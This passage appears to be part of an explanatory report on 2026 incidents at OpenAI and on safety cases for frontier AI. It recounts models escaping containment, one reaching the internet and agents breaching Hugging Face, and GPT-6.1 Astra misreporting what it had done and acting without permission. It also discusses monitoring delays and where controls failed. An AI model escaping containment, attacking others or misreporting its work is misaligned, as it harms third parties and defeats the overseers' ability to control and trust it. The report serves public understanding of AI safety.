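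On 20 September, despite the stronger isolation, another model escaped during training by exploiting a misconfigured network setting, which gave it limited access to the internet. The monitoring worked this time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

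Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base.

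The table separates what the models tended to do from the controls that should have stopped them.

| Case | Trained behaviour | Containment and monitoring | How OpenAI found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model | Kept trying to get past restrictions | The sandbox had a flaw | Monitored internal use |
| Hugging Face, July | Broke into another company during a test | Agents escaped and monitoring raised no alarm | Hugging Face told it |
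| Training run, 20 September | Took an opening to reach the internet | The network had a flaw, but monitoring worked | Its own monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deceived users and exceeded its permission | No failure reported | Tests before release |

This record is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has become quicker to notice failures. In July it learned of the failure from the victim days later, while in September its own system flagged one within minutes. The GPT-6.1 Astra case also shows that tests can stop a release when the bad behaviour is common enough to measure. The evidence on prevention is weaker, because containment failed in both July and September, and the newer Astra model behaved worse than the one before it.

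OpenAI also ran its new monitoring system on the records of the July attack. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the system with that attack in mind, so this result is weaker evidence than the September incident, which was new.

OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports, but the order may come late. If an alert takes 30 minutes and staff take another 30 to assess it, harmful activity could continue for an hour. A one-hour response would have been fast enough in July, but not if the agents had needed only ten minutes to do the damage.

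OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI's attempts to break its own containment had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and further misconfigurations. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the Hugging Face incident showed why the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. In November, OpenAI also agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

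Outsiders still can't tell how often these failures happen. OpenAI began publishing regular reports on misbehaviour in September, but they are not a full list and don't measure frequency (The Standard, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*). It had acknowledged some incidents only after other people reported them. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Even if the figure of 80 is right, outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from it because nobody has published the number of comparable runs.

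### Safety cases

A developer with tests, safeguards and a record of repairs still has to explain why together they are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that AI developers could use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

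The pharmacy's safety case might begin with the claim that its assistant and dispenser will cause no more than one serious overdose in ten years. Tests on real questions would support an upper bound on how often the assistant asks for the wrong dose. A proof would show that the dispenser enforces its daily limit, and an audit would show how often the recorded weights are wrong. The pharmacy would then explain how these findings together support the claim. A reviewer could accept the proof and still object that the audit was too small.

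OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines published in September 2026, states that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover the use of a model inside the company or by the public. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

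Under the guidelines, each case must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the review in detail. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relies on that case. These rules should expose some bad assumptions, including that safeguards fail separately.

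Layered safeguards and repair can't supply evidence about failures that nobody has seen. The guidelines call for monitors that reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour, but developers can't measure how many failures of an unknown kind a monitor would miss. Anyone making a safety case would have to assume that the monitor also catches enough of these failures, or that they are rare or mild enough to accept. They would also have to assume that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, that no common cause defeats all the safeguards, and that people would notice and survive the first failure of a new kind.

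thezvi praises the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would help with rare failures, because blocked attempts should be more common than successful ones. Developers could then learn from near misses before the safeguards failed together.

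Reviewers also have to allow for the chance that the argument itself is wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, and the reviewers are 99% confident that its reasoning is sound. If an unsound argument would mean a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, the overall chance is about 11 in a million:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

Most of that comes from the 1% doubt about the argument. To reduce that doubt, reviewers would need a record of how often similar safety cases had been right, but OpenAI only began introducing its own safety cases in the autumn of 2026.
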